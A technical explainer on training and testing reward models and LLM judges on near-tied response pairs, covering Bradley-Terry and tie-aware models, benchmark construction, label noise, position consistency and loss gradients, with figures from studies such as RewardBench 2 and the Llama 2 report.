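# Training reward models and judges to separate near-tied responses

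## Reward models, judges and the problem of near-tied responses

Reward models and judges are language models that assess text written by other language models. They can compare two responses to a prompt and indicate which is better, so that a person does not have to make every comparison. Developers use them to rank chatbots on benchmarks, to pick the best of several drafts, and to supply a training signal for tasks where no program can check the answer. They err most often when the two responses are close in quality. Better training can reduce the errors that come from a lack of skill. Other errors occur on pairs that have no right answer, and more training on those pairs can do harm.

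### Scores and verdicts

A scalar reward model outputs one number for a prompt and a response, without written reasoning. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of open chat models, describes a typical construction. The team took a trained chat model and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score. Annotators compared more than a million response pairs (two responses to the same prompt). The team then trained the model to score the response an annotator chose higher than the one the annotator rejected.

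The rule that links scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses. The probability that a person prefers A depends only on the margin, $r_A - r_B$. A margin of zero gives 50%, one point gives about 73%, and three points about 95%. Training on a pair pushes the reward model to widen the margin in favour of the chosen response. This push weakens as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

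A judge is a language model that generates its verdict or score as text, with or without reasoning before it. A pairwise judge receives both responses and picks one. A pointwise judge scores one response at a time, for example from 0 to 10, and comparing the scores gives the ranking. With either design, developers need a gold label for each training or test pair, which is the verdict they treat as correct. The label may come from an annotator, a stronger model or an answer key.

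These designs differ in how easily they can produce a tie. A scalar reward model outputs a number with many decimal places, so two different responses almost never get the same score. *IRPM* (2026), a paper on training pointwise judges, points out that such a judge can easily give both responses a 7 on a short scale. A pairwise judge can return a tie only if its instructions allow one.

Developers use scores and verdicts to train the policy, the model that writes the responses. The simplest method is to sample several responses to a prompt, score them all, and fine-tune the policy on the winner. Meta used this method alone for the early versions of Llama 2's chat model and later added reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more probable. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) notes that many reinforcement learning algorithms use the difference between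 each response's reward and the average of its batch. If four equally good responses receive scores of 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, the average is zero, so the algorithm makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely, although the policy has nothing to learn from the comparison. GRPO, a popular algorithm, also divides this difference by the spread of the scores, which magnifies small gaps.

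### What a near tie can be

A near-tied pair is two responses that differ little in quality by some stated measure, such as the gap in their scores or ranks, or how much annotators disagree about them. The measure needs to be stated because different situations can produce the same value. The responses may be equally good, one may be slightly better in a way a careful reader could detect, or people may disagree about the pair because they value different things. A model that is better at detecting small differences in quality will improve only on pairs where one response is slightly better.

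Many prompts have several equally good answers. Viswanathan and colleagues use the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", for which any singles or doubles champion is a correct answer. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both won titles that year. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who did not win a title. A policy trained on those scores would learn to name Djokovic, and would be rewarded slightly more for incorrectly naming Sock than for naming Farah.

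They describe this failure by separating two properties that ordinary accuracy combines. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better response scores higher when the two differ in quality. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score the same, within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of three points, Skywork V1 reached 83.3% discriminative ability and 25% specificity in the Wimbledon example.

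Treating small margins as ties only partly fixes this. Viswanathan and colleagues consider an idealised case in which true quality comes in whole steps and the reward model adds noise of less than half a step in either direction. Such a model never ranks a worse response above a better one, so it would earn a perfect score on most benchmarks. But with no tolerance for small margins, it gives different scores to almost every pair of equally good responses. Widening the tolerance to a fraction ε of a step raises specificity to ε(2 − ε) but lowers discriminative ability on neighbouring steps to 1 − ε²/2. The average of the two peaks at 5/6, when ε is two thirds. They instead propose sorting scores into a few discrete levels, so that responses on the same level earn the same reward.

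The Bradley–Terry model adds to the difficulty because its two win probabilities always sum to one, leaving no probability for a tie. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model scored two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", at 7.719 and 7.469. A baseline method in the paper takes the highest- and lowest-scored responses in each group as winner and loser, so it trained the model to widen that gap. Because the answers did not differ in quality, the model could learn only from their wording. This single case was chosen to illustrate the failure and does not show how often it occurs.

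Statisticians have long had models that allow ties. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which trains language models on tournaments between their own moral arguments, uses one from 1967 by Rao and Kupper. In each argument's win probability, their formula multiplies the opponent's strength by a factor greater than one. The two win probabilities therefore sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability of a tie. With a factor of 1.5, two equally strong arguments each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time.

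Benchmark designers have also begun to test for this problem. One of the six equally weighted domains in *RewardBench 2* (2025) consists of prompts with several valid answers. A reward model does well in this domain if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

In other pairs, one response is slightly better. Two solutions to an algebra problem may be identical until one drops a minus sign in the last line. A patient reader would see which is better, and a model that doesn't has made a mistake. The Llama 2 report gives an early measurement of how accuracy falls as pairs get closer, because Meta's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the response they chose. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and the table gives the accuracy of each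 on its own test set.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

On the closest pairs, both models did little better than a coin toss. Both date from 2023, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. Poor discrimination is also only part of the reason for the low scores in the bottom row. "Negligibly better or unsure" surely includes pairs that were equally good and pairs on which another annotator would have chosen differently, so even a perfect reader would not have scored 100%. Meta reports that its annotators agreed with one another less on similar responses.

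Finally, people may disagree for reasons that closer reading won't resolve. One reader wants a short answer and another wants a thorough one, and on moral and political questions the disagreement is deeper. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) assembled ten datasets of such questions that each have two defensible stances. Where they had human answers, they generally kept only questions on which no more than 70% of people gave the same reply. They then tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, first as writers answering the questions and then as judges of short texts defending each side. The models could always choose a neutral answer or a tie. They were often neutral as writers but much less so as judges, and pairwise judging reduced neutrality the most.

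Some of the lost neutrality may be legitimate, because the judges were comparing arguments of up to 100 words, and one argument can be better written than its rival even when neither stance is right. Radharapu and colleagues observed that judges attended more to the quality of reasoning and presentation than to the stance. But on the datasets with human answers, the judges with the most consistent stances also matched the spread of human opinion least well. Training such a judge to be more decisive would make it worse at representing what people think. These pairs require either a decision about whose preferences should count or permission to record a split.

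We often can't tell from votes alone whether annotators are close to indifferent or split into two camps with firm, opposite views. A 13 to 12 vote could come from either. A tie option helps because indifferent annotators can use it and committed ones will not.

### Why close pairs matter more as policies improve

A weak policy produces some good responses, some mediocre ones and some that fail outright. A fairly crude reward model can sort these, and the policy improves by avoiding the failures. Once failures are rare, the remaining differences between responses are small, and training helps only if the reward model judges them correctly.

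Meta's team, by contrast, argued in 2023 that accuracy on clearly distinct responses mattered most for improving Llama 2's chat model. That was reasonable for a policy whose samples still varied a good deal, but it is less convincing for one that answers competently nearly every time, because few of its response pairs are clearly distinct.

Some evidence suggests that samples from the same model resemble each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between responses from the same model exceeded 0.8. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

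That contrast overstates the effect. Responses to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they will look more alike than responses to unrelated prompts, even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter baseline of paired responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 roughly two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than the first contrast suggested. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more diverse.

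Neither study measured how close the responses were in quality, and similar wording doesn't guarantee similar quality, as the dropped minus sign shows. The studies also didn't follow a policy through training to see whether its responses grew closer together. The claim that near-tied pairs become more common as policies improve therefore rests mainly on the reasoning above.

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each response and 25 preferences for each response pair, and compared them with scores from reward models and judges. Agreement dropped on responses that people had rated as similar in quality, and also on responses that people had disagreed about. Some drop on the similar-quality responses was inevitable, because a correlation shrinks when the range of the data narrows, even if the errors stay the same size. The result is therefore consistent with weaker judgment on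 close pairs but cannot show how much weaker.

### How often people see a tie

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, shows near ties at a larger scale. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes that answer A is better, answer B is better, they tie, or both are bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*).

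Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes (votes that named a winner). The median tie rate was 11.4% across all the pairs and 21.1% among those with win rates within ten percentage points of even. Ties were more frequent where the models were more evenly matched, with a correlation of −0.575 between tie rate and margin across all the pairs.

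Lee measures margins between models, not between single responses. Two models can each win half their contests because their responses are always close in quality, or because each is far better on a different half of the prompts. The higher tie rate among evenly matched models suggests that they do produce more near-tied pairs, but most votes on their responses were still not ties. The sample is also small. Lee's main analysis had 34 model pairs with enough votes, and only six of them had small margins.

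Lee also calculates how many votes it takes to establish that a preference exists. For a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number is about 2.63 divided by the square of the margin, where the margin is the distance of the win rate from one half. A model that wins 82% of decisive votes needs 26 of them, and one that wins 55% needs about 1,050. The same arithmetic applies when many people judge a single response pair, so reliable gold labels are hard to get for close pairs. If 55% of people prefer one response, a majority vote of three annotators will pick it only about 57% of the time.

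Labels made from Arena votes should also keep "tie" and "both are bad" separate. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties did not change. A dataset that merges the two as "no winner" would appear to contain more near ties each month, even though the change was in voters' standards.

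### Two families of training

Supervised training adjusts a model to reproduce the gold labels on pairs of responses. A scalar reward model learns to score the chosen response higher, while a judge learns through supervised fine-tuning to reproduce a given verdict, often with reasoning that a stronger model wrote.

In reinforcement learning, the judge writes several judgments of the same pair, and each receives a reward based on how well it fits the gold label. With group-normalised advantages, training makes a judgment more likely if its reward is above the group average and less likely if it is below.

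Accuracy, stability, resource use and generalisation all matter in choosing between them. Stability means that training doesn't collapse and that the finished judge gives the same verdict when someone repeats the question or swaps the order of the responses. Resource use includes the labels and the computation for training and for every later verdict. Generalisation means staying accurate on new kinds of task and on the responses of a policy that has been learning from the judge's scores.

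## Building training and test sets of near-tied pairs

Supervised training and reinforcement learning both depend on gold labels, and near-tied pairs are the hardest to label. Annotators often miss the same differences that models tend to miss. Developers therefore look for ways to make pairs that are close in quality but where they already know which response is better.

### Where close pairs come from

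One way to build near-tied pairs is to sample the same policy several times on the same prompt. The responses share a style, a typical length and a level of skill, so the differences between them are often small. *RewardBench 2* does this in its test of precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". All four responses to a prompt come from one model, so they are about equally good in other respects, and a program checks which ones obey the instruction. JudgeBench, a 2025 benchmark for judges, also draws both responses from one strong model and pairs a right answer with a wrong one.

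When no program can check the answer, sampling responses doesn't show which one is better. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a checklist for each prompt to decide. They sampled responses from a model that answers questions about images, and a judge scored each response 0, 0.5 or 1 on every checklist item. They ran the judge three times, took the median score for each item, and summed the medians, giving more weight to important items.

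Yu and colleagues kept the pairs with the widest score gaps because they wanted clear training signals. A developer who wants near-tied pairs could use the same method but keep the pairs with the narrowest gaps. Yu and colleagues also required the rejected response to fail at least one essential item or earn only partial credit on two. This rule would matter more for near-tied pairs, because it ensures that even a small gap reflects an identifiable fault.

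Another approach starts with a correct answer and introduces a small error. The edit determines the label, so nobody has to vote on which response is better. The first *RewardBench* included pairs in which one response had a subtle but verifiable fault, such as a bug or an incorrect fact. Its successor compared subtle factual errors that models were instructed to make with errors that models had made unprompted. The unprompted errors were harder for reward models to detect. Deliberate errors may leave traces that natural mistakes lack, so a test built only from edits can overstate accuracy on real responses.

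In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) changed the prompt instead. They had language models write four responses to each prompt in different styles, varying formality, length and technical detail, for example. A model then wrote a new prompt to suit each response. In one case, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. The new prompt determines which response fits, so none has to be better in general. The best of 24 reward models and judges picked the intended response in 69.97% of pairs. Zhou and Li did not measure how close the responses were in quality. The labels also depend on how well each new prompt suits its response, and they checked a 20% sample of the prompts by hand.

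RM-Bench, an older benchmark, tests whether a reward model notices subtle changes in content and is not swayed by differences in style. It reuses prompts from the first RewardBench and varies the style and length of the responses. This catches reward models that judge responses by their polish, a particular danger on close pairs because the responses differ so little in substance.

The easiest approach is to search an existing dataset for pairs with small score gaps. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They searched UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 response pairs rated by language models, and found 7,387 pairs with ratings less than half a point apart.

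The source of the scores matters with this approach, because a reward model may give nearly equal scores to responses whose difference it cannot detect. Different measures also select different pairs. Pang and colleagues found that pairs with close ratings tended to have close reward-model scores but to be further apart in meaning, as measured by embeddings. They attribute this greater distance to the embedding model, though responses with little in common may also often be equally good.

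### Ranking edited answers by quality

de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, combined editing with selection. They trained and tested judges on five medical tasks, two of which allow partly correct answers. One task is to extract the key elements of a clinical trial from its summary. The other, MedCalc, is to find the right values in a patient's notes and put them into a clinical formula. For these two tasks, they built pairs as follows:

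1. **Mutate.** Generate several candidate answers by altering the material. For trial summaries, add or delete phrases. For formulas, change an input number.
2. **Score.** Compare each candidate with the known correct answer. Trial summaries get an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and surplus phrases. Formulas get a squared error, the square of the distance between the candidate's result and the correct one.
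3. **Rank.** Sort the candidates from best to worst.
4. **Bin by rank gap.** For every possible pair, count how many places apart the two candidates are. Divide the range of possible gaps evenly into hard, medium and easy bands, with the smallest gaps in the hard band.
5. **Drop pairs that are too close.** Remove any pair whose scores differ by 0.05 or less.
6. **Draw.** Take one pair per source text, favouring bands that are short of pairs, and randomly decide which response goes first.

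With ten candidates, the rank gap runs from 1 to 9. Gaps of 1 to 3 count as hard, 4 to 6 as medium and 7 to 9 as easy. This gives 24 hard pairs, 15 medium ones and 6 easy ones before the cut-off removes any, so the last step has to balance the bands.

A reimplementation should take the gold label from the ranking, as the paper's algorithm and worked examples do. The paper's formula instead picks the response with the higher score, which is the worse response when the score measures error.

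Rank gap tracks difficulty. An untrained judge with 8 billion parameters was right on 62% of hard pairs, 72% of medium ones and 79% of easy ones. But rank gap is only a stand-in for the quality gap. If three candidates have squared errors of 0, 1 and 400, the last two are neighbours in the ranking although one is far worse. The 0.05 cut-off sets only a minimum difference, so a developer who wants only near-tied pairs should also set an upper limit on the score gap.

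The paper's MedCalc example shows what can happen at the other extreme. The notes describe a 71-year-old man, and the question asks for his creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter the blood. For a man, the formula is:

$$\text{clearance} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight in kg}}{72 \times \text{creatinine in mg/dL}}$$

A male patient has a creatinine of 1.42 and a correct adjusted weight of 52.35 kg. One response uses that weight and calculates a creatinine clearance of 35.33 mL per minute, while the other uses 52.7 kg and gets 35.57. Their squared errors are 0 and about 0.054, so the pair narrowly meets the cut-off.

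The label is exact because only one response has the right weight, but the results differ by less than 1%. The correct result would have changed by about as much if the laboratory had reported creatinine of 1.43 instead of 1.42. This difference probably wouldn't affect any treatment decision. A judge can learn from the pair to check arithmetic, but if it also learns that the second response is much worse, its scores will be a poor signal for training a policy.

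De Oliveira and colleagues used the same cut-off for both tasks, which is part of the problem. A difference of 0.05 is a twentieth of the whole F1 scale, but as a squared error it means 0.22 mL per minute here and something quite different for a formula with other units. A separate cut-off for each formula, based on what would matter to a doctor, would remove trivial pairs like this one.

### What small-margin pairs did for a policy

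Many developers avoid these difficulties by discarding close pairs. Pang and colleagues tested whether this wastes useful data. They trained policies rather than reward models, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

Pang and colleagues started from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on response pairs without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the policy as the baseline. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and trained a LLaMA-3-8B policy on 5,000 pairs from each. The policy did best with the widest gaps and worst with the narrowest. They suspect the cause is a known problem with DPO, which can lower the probability of both responses when the two are very similar.

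They then proposed MixDPO, which sorts the pairs from the widest gap to the narrowest. It applies DPO to pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, then switches to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response for the 7,387 closer pairs. They compared the two methods on three chat benchmarks, all judged by GPT-4.1. The length-controlled win rate in the table corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

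| Benchmark (LLaMA-3-8B policy) | DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 9.37% | 14.42% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 16.77% | 36.65% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 20.4% | 16.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 5.94 | 6.17 |

MixDPO did clearly better on AlpacaEval 2 but worse on Arena-Hard. With a Mistral-7B policy, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 5.14% to 7.67% and left the Arena-Hard score almost unchanged.

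The gain also depended heavily on which pairs received supervised fine-tuning. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1, the length-controlled win rate fell to 6.48%, and at 1.5 it fell to 3.80%, about the same as before any preference training. In another test, they swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest tenth to simulate rating errors. The raw win rate was still 30.31%, but the length-controlled rate dropped to 8.72%, slightly below plain DPO. Ratings from language models could easily contain errors of that size.

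Supervised fine-tuning ignores the rejected response, so the label only determines which text the policy imitates. Even the favourable results therefore do not show that the policy learned anything from the comparisons in close pairs. It may have improved because the chosen responses were good examples, and the rejected ones might have worked nearly as well. A scalar reward model does not generate text, so it cannot learn from a pair by imitation. The study gives some reason to keep close pairs in a policy's training data, but little reason to trust their labels when training a reward model.

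### Dropping, keeping or labelling ties

When two responses have equal scores, a developer can name a winner anyway, drop the pair, or record a tie. Pang and colleagues tried the first option with DPO, training on 2,000 pairs of equally rated good responses and, separately, on 2,000 pairs of equally rated poor ones. The LLaMA policy's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.73% to 2.68% with the good pairs and 2.88% with the poor ones, while the Mistral policy's rose from 2.39% to 4.20% and 3.27%. These changes are small and in opposite directions, so they give no reason to expect a benefit. A reward model trained this way may learn from wording alone, as with the two correct answers about colour film.

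Dropping ties is more common, and it can remove most of the data. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer 100 legal questions, each with six sets of retrieved documents, which gave 3,600 possible comparisons. A judge labelled whether each response attempted an answer, stayed faithful to the documents, reached the correct conclusion and was complete. The first of these criteria on which two responses differed decided the winner. Dropping ties left 1,220 pairs, about a third of the total.

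Many of the dropped pairs probably did differ in quality, because the labels were coarse. Completeness, for example, was marked only as present or absent. When the documents did not contain the answer, the method checked only whether a response admitted this, so two invented answers counted as a tie even if one was much more misleading. Tied responses in such a dataset received the same labels but may not be equally good.

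Franzone and colleagues also had other judges label the same responses. The new labels kept the same winner in 91.7% of pairs and reversed it in 1.2%. Most of the remaining 7% presumably became ties. If so, the judges disagreed more about whether the responses differed in quality than about which was better.

Researchers often drop ties from test sets too. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of judges that use written criteria, left out the Ties domain of RewardBench 2 because it did not fit the study's set-up, which reduced the benchmark from 1,865 cases to 1,763. Yu and colleagues excluded tied pairs from all their tests of judges. Lee discarded tied votes when finding the minimum number of votes needed to detect a difference between two models, and other ways of counting ties only raised that number. These choices suit the studies' purposes, but accuracy on the remaining pairs cannot show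 whether a judge wrongly prefers one of two equally good responses.

Recording ties preserves the information that two responses were judged about equal. Training on ties requires a loss or reward that can handle them, which ordinary Bradley–Terry training lacks. A developer without one should drop ties from the training set but keep them in the test set and score them separately. Storing the original votes or scores with the verdict also lets others choose their own threshold for a tie.

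### How wrong labels limit measured accuracy

Suppose a judge picks the better response with probability *a*, and the gold label is wrong with probability *e*. The judge agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, then:

$$\text{measured agreement} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)a$$

If 20% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect judge scores 80% and a judge that is right 70% of the time scores 62%. The measured difference is 18 points instead of the real 30, so a developer needs roughly 2.8 times as many pairs to detect it.

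Label errors distort measured accuracy much more on close pairs. When opinion splits 55 to 45 and three annotators vote, about 42.5% of labels are wrong, so a perfect judge scores 57.5% and a judge that is right 70% of the time scores 53%. A developer could greatly improve a judge and see little change in its score.

The formula can also be used to estimate true accuracy from measured agreement. Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 agreed with 54.7% of labels on its closest pairs. Its true accuracy on those pairs was 54.7% if every label was correct, but 73.5% if 40% of the labels were wrong, so finding the true accuracy requires an estimate of the label error.

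One way to estimate the label error rate is to have two annotators label the same pairs independently. If each is wrong with probability *e*, they agree with probability 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*), which is 68% when *e* is 20%. Two language models are a poor substitute because they may make the same mistakes. If the same model labels the training and test sets, a judge can also score above the accuracy ceiling implied by the error rate, by learning that model's errors.

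Many benchmark designers reduce label error by keeping only pairs on which the labellers agree. *RewardBench 2* used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to check the answers to its factuality questions and discarded the roughly 30% of cases on which the two models disagreed. *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which covers text and images, uses pairs with a strong consensus among human experts. People score above 90% on it, while leading judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 66–75%. Because the labels are so reliable, most of this gap must come from the judges' errors.

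Filtering for labeller agreement tends to remove the closest pairs, because those are the ones labellers disagree on. Edited answers avoid this problem because the label is known from the start, however small the edit. This is the main advantage of the rank-gap method, but the differences it produces may be artificial or trivial.

### Testing a judge on close pairs

A single average can hide poor performance on close pairs, so a test should report accuracy separately for each band of margins. The margins should come from a source other than the model under test. If each model's own scores define which pairs are close, each model is tested on a different set, and the results are not comparable.

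A pairwise judge should also be given every pair in both orders. Its position consistency is the share of pairs on which it picks the same response both times. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 24% of pairs and picks whichever response comes first on the other 76%. Its accuracy is 62%, because picking the first response is right half the time. Another judge could have the same accuracy without ever changing its verdict when the order changes, so accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

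de Oliveira and colleagues put the better response first or second at random, which stops a judge from gaining by always favouring one position. They did not test both orders of each pair, so their results do not include position consistency. A stricter rule is to count a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. Random guessing then scores 25%, and always picking the first response scores zero.

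A consistent judge can still prefer the wrong response every time. On a true tie, a verdict that changes with the order of the responses may be useful, because it shows that the judge has no firm preference. Scalar reward models have no order to swap, but they can be sensitive to the prompt's wording. Zhou and Li tested this by wording each prompt three ways and checking whether a model ranked the four responses identically each time.

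Judges that sample their text can also change their verdict on identical input. De Oliveira and colleagues ran each comparison three times and used the majority verdict to measure accuracy. To measure stability, they took the share of pairs on which at least one verdict was right and subtracted the share on which all three were. A judge with a 70% chance of being right on each run of every pair would have a majority accuracy of 78% and a gap of 63 points between the two shares. A judge that never changes its verdict and is right on 78% of pairs would have the same majority accuracy but a gap of zero. The researchers also counted outputs with no readable verdict separately from wrong verdicts, since formatting failures and bad judgments need different fixes.

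Repeated runs do not increase the number of pairs, which determines how precise the result is. The hard band in *Beyond Correctness* has 439 pairs, and the untrained judge's accuracy on it was 62%. The 95% interval is:

$$\pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{439}} \approx \pm 0.045$$

The true figure could plausibly be from 57.5% to 66.5%. Narrowing the interval to two points either side would take about 2,260 pairs. Franzone and colleagues had 156 test pairs, which gives an interval of nearly eight points either side at similar accuracy. They report Wilson intervals, which are more reliable than this simple formula for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%.

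These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. The 1,220 pairs in the legal dataset come from only 100 questions, so a judge that misunderstands one question may get many pairs wrong, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives. Taking one pair per source text, as de Oliveira and colleagues did, avoids this. All pairs from a prompt should go into the same set, either training or test, so that a judge can't score well by remembering prompts from training.

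A paired test on the same pairs compares two judges better than checking whether their intervals overlap. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that one judge got right and the other got wrong. Suppose a new judge is right on 14 more of the 439 pairs than the old one, a gain of about three points. The gain is significant at the 5% level if the new judge fixed 27 errors and introduced 13, but not if it fixed 57 and introduced 43, because with that many changes a difference of 14 could easily arise by chance. De Oliveira and colleagues found that, in the hard band, a three-point gain from one kind of training was not significant, while a seven-point gain from another was.

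### How RewardBench 2 scores ties

RewardBench 2 is unusual in testing both small differences and ties. The 102 prompts in its Ties domain include "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 3.0 and the incorrect answer "brown" 2.8. It ranks both correct answers above the wrong one but still loses marks because it separates the correct answers by 2.0 points and puts "green" only 0.2 above "brown".

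Good results elsewhere do not guarantee a good result on ties. These are some of the leading models from the benchmark's 2025 paper:

| Model | Type | Average of six domains | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | Judge | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar reward model | 78.4 | 72.9 |
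| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge | 75.4 | 67.2 |

The model with the best average is more than nine points behind LMUnit on ties. With only 102 prompts, smaller differences in that column may be due to chance.

In the other five domains, one of four responses is correct, so random guessing scores 25%. The team tested general-purpose judges by asking them either to pick the best response or to rate each one separately from 1 to 10, and reported the better result. Judges often gave several responses the same rating. When the correct response ties for first place, the judge earns half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie, so a judge that can't separate the responses scores the same as random guessing.

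The models in the table are more than a year old. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page collects RewardBench 2 results for 188 models and configurations and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. About 2% of the scores on the page are fractions that come from ties.

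## Supervised training of scalar reward models on close pairs

A scalar reward model normally learns from a near-tied pair the same way it learns from a clear one. In HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences from Anthropic, one user wants help planning an outdoor running routine. One response asks "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other asks "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The label favours the first. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) reports that ten reward models trained on this dataset gave the pair an average margin of 0.0027. Most people would probably call the two responses tied, but the dataset has no label for ties.

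### The loss and its gradient

Let *d* be the margin between responses A and B, and σ the logistic function, so that the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring A is σ(*d*). Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labels. If a fraction *p* of labels favour A, the average loss on the pair is:

$$L(d) = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)$$

The slope of log σ(*d*) is 1 − σ(*d*), and the slope of log σ(−*d*) is −σ(*d*). Therefore:

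$$\frac{dL}{dd} = -p\,(1-\sigma(d)) + (1-p)\,\sigma(d) = \sigma(d) - p$$

Training moves the margin against this gradient, so the average pull towards A is *p* − σ(*d*), the share of labels that favour A minus the share the model predicts. It is zero when *d* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the two responses start with equal scores. If everyone prefers A, the gradient on the score margin has magnitude 0.5, and the margin can grow without limit. If 55% prefer A, the average gradient has magnitude of only 0.05, and the margin should stop growing at 0.20.

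Each label pulls with a strength of 0.5, in the right direction 55% of the time and the wrong direction 45% of the time, so the pull of 0.05 is only an average. Even after averaging 100 independent labels, the standard error is about 0.05, so one label on such a pair is nearly all noise.

Most datasets have one label per pair, so *p* in the formula is either 1 or 0, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A simple model has to give similar pairs similar margins, so conflicting labels cancel out and it can settle near 0.20, the correct margin for votes that split 55 to 45. A language model with billions of parameters can memorise each pair and give it a much larger margin in favour of whichever response the label picked. Too large a margin can raise the loss on new votes far more than the correct margin lowers it. For that split, the average loss is 0.693 at a margin of zero, 0.688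 at the correct margin and 1.40 at a margin of 3.

The problem gets worse late in training. Once a clear pair reaches a margin of 3, the gradient of its loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude below 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a close pair still at zero. The remaining updates therefore come mostly from close pairs and wrong labels. Consistent with this, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that accuracy on held-out pairs did not fall with further training when the training data contained no wrong labels.

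A reward model ranks two responses by the sign of the margin between their scores, so overconfidence alone does not put them in the wrong order. Dividing every score by ten would make the model less confident but leave its accuracy unchanged. A remedy for overconfidence improves ranking on unseen close pairs only if it changes what the model rewards in a text, for example by keeping it from learning quirks of wording that only help it fit noisy labels.

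### Margins, soft labels and label smoothing

For Llama 2, Meta's team tried subtracting a margin *m* inside the loss, which became −log σ(*d* − *m*), and used a larger margin when the annotator's preference was clearer. Other developers turn the same ratings into soft labels, which replace the 1 for a chosen response with a probability. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives typical values for both methods. The table lists these values and shows how strongly each method pushes the two scores apart when they are equal.

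| Annotator's rating | Required margin | Pull at *d* = 0 | Soft label | Pull at *d* = 0 | Margin where the soft label stops pulling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 2.94 |
| Better | 2 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

The required margin gives clear pairs more influence on training but leaves the closest pairs with the ordinary loss, so it doesn't stop their score gaps from growing. It also relies on the developer being able to guess how many points separate "better" from "slightly better". Meta removed the margin term for Llama 3, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

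A related method, from the HelpSteer2 dataset, multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. Close pairs therefore count for less in training, but the weight does not change how large the gap between the two scores must be before a pair stops affecting the model.

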